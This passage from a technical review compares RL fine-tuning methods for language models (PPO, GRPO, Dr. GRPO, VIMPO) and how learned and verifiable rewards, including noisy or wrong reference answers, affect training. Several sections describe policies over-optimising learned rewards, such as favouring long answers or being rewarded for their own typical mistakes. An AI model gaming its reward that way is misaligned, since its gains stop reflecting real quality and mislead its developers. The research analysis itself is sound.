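The results for $\lambda$ and clipping are training rewards, which can rise even if quality does not, and they come from fairly short responses. On long reasoning problems, Yuan and colleagues found much lower accuracy with a policy $\lambda$ of 1 than with 0.99, so the argument that gradients vary little may not hold for responses of thousands of tokens.

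Replacing the value model with a group baseline removes several sources of error. The baseline needs no starting weights, pretraining or learning rate, and it cannot underestimate the reward for unfinished text. It also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt, which a value model would have to learn.

A group baseline does not remove reward errors that differ between responses to the same prompt. Overrating one response still raises its advantage and lowers those of the others. If a reward model overrates long answers, training on a group with both long and short answers reinforces the long ones, as PPO would. Random reward noise also enters the baseline, so in a group of four, the noise variance of each advantage is a third higher than with a noise-free baseline.

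Methods without a value model also failed in experiments with learned rewards. GRPO collapsed in Zhu, Dou and colleagues' customer-service test, and Dr. GRPO over-optimised in Ono and colleagues' summarisation test. Removing the value model therefore prevents the failures it causes, but does not prevent over-optimisation.

GRPO works with learned reward models, as in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, as well as with rewards from a rule or test. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that does not require an estimated reward model, but that is true only if a rule or test supplies the reward.

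### Rewards from a rule or test

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer. The policy can't earn this reward through length or a confident tone alone. According to Lambert, many developers who use verifiable rewards also turn off the KL penalty, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. But the check depends on accurate reference answers, and it can't measure qualities that have no clear right answer.

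Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

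Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong answers. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were, and they conclude that no level of noise is safe. The evidence is weaker at the low end because MATH-500 has 500 problems, so its standard error at 80% accuracy is 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point loss. The steady decline as noise increased is more convincing than the figure at 10%.

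When half the answers were wrong, none of five newer algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. This included one that corrects for known error rates, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates.

Errors made by people were just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

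Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, found more tolerance for a different kind of reward error. They compared GRPO with VIMPO after flipping each correct-or-incorrect reward independently with 25% probability. VIMPO has no separate value model but still gives each token its own advantage. To calculate it, VIMPO takes the token's log ratio between the policy and the reference policy, subtracts the average log ratio over all the tokens the policy could have written at that point, and multiplies the result by $\beta$. A separate loss trains the policy so that these advantages add up to the response's reward minus the group mean. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

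| Rewards | Before training | GRPO | VIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, full training | 21.1% | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| 25% flipped, 200 steps | 21.1% | 32.2% | 35.9% |

Both methods still improved the model a good deal. The two rows differ in training length as well as noise, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the flips. VIMPO led GRPO by 3.7 points with flipped rewards and by 2.1 without them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the lead was larger with flipped rewards because individual rewards do not directly set the advantages in VIMPO's policy update. However, flipped rewards still enter through the other loss, and each result comes from a single seed.

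### Why results on noisy rewards disagree

Zhu and Kang cite two earlier studies, both from 2025, that suggested wrong rewards hardly matter. Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, trained on answers that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5% of the accuracy reached with correct ones. Lv and colleagues reported large gains even with 40% of rewards flipped at random. Several differences help explain the conflict.

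Some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Zhu and Kang checked 20 examples from Shao and colleagues' dataset and found that 8 had correct answers, either because the problem had several solutions or because the checker missed an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave the 9-point loss on MATH-500.

The kind of error matters too. If a checker flips 25% of rewards at random in each direction, half the signal is left, and correct responses still get higher rewards on average. But if the reference answer is wrong, every correct response to that problem fails, so the false-negative rate is 100%. If 30% of the wrong responses match the reference answer, the signal is $1 - 0.3 - 1 = -0.3$, and the average update makes correct responses less likely. More samples cannot average this out, because the reference answer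 is the same every time.

Wrong answers are especially harmful if the policy already tends to give them. The wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' dataset came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Zhu and Kang trained the same model on them, it earned 149% more reward than on correct answers, because it was rewarded for its own typical mistakes. Its outputs also became less varied.

Training on random numbers as reference answers did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. GRPO's scaling of advantages may be part of the reason. If only one response in a group of 16 matches a random number by luck, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so GRPO reinforces it very strongly.

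The studies also use different baselines, so both results can be true. Shao and colleagues reported gains of up to 24% over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how much worse the model does than one trained on correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that training brings out reasoning patterns the model learned in pretraining, and a reward for boxed answers worked as well as training on wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang gave the models several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one, so its gain on single attempts did not reflect a wider ability to solve problems.

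Training thus tolerates random mistakes in verifiable rewards fairly well but not repeated ones, much as it does with learned rewards. Verifiable rewards also do not prevent PPO's value model from destabilizing training, as the collapse in Yuan and colleagues' long reasoning runs showed.

### What developers still use

Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO with a reward model, while DPO often scored highest on academic benchmarks. Early in 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and used it in online reinforcement learning. They cited reports from 2023 and 2024, and their description covers any online algorithm, so it does not show that PPO was still standard.

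Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the choice depends on the task:

- **Chat and summaries.** Learned reward models are still common. Malik and colleagues used them with PPO, as did *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, while Ono and colleagues used Dr. GRPO and Wang, Wu and colleagues used GRPO, RLOO and GSPO.
- **Mathematics and code.** Rules and tests usually supply the reward, most often with GRPO or a variant of it. Zhu and Kang describe verifiable rewards as a widely used way to improve reasoning.
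- **Long reasoning.** Some researchers have brought the value model back. VAPO uses one with a 32-billion-parameter policy, and Shen and colleagues use one with a 397-billion-parameter policy.

These are mostly research experiments. They show that learned reward models, value models and PPO are all still used, but not how often developers choose them for the models they release.
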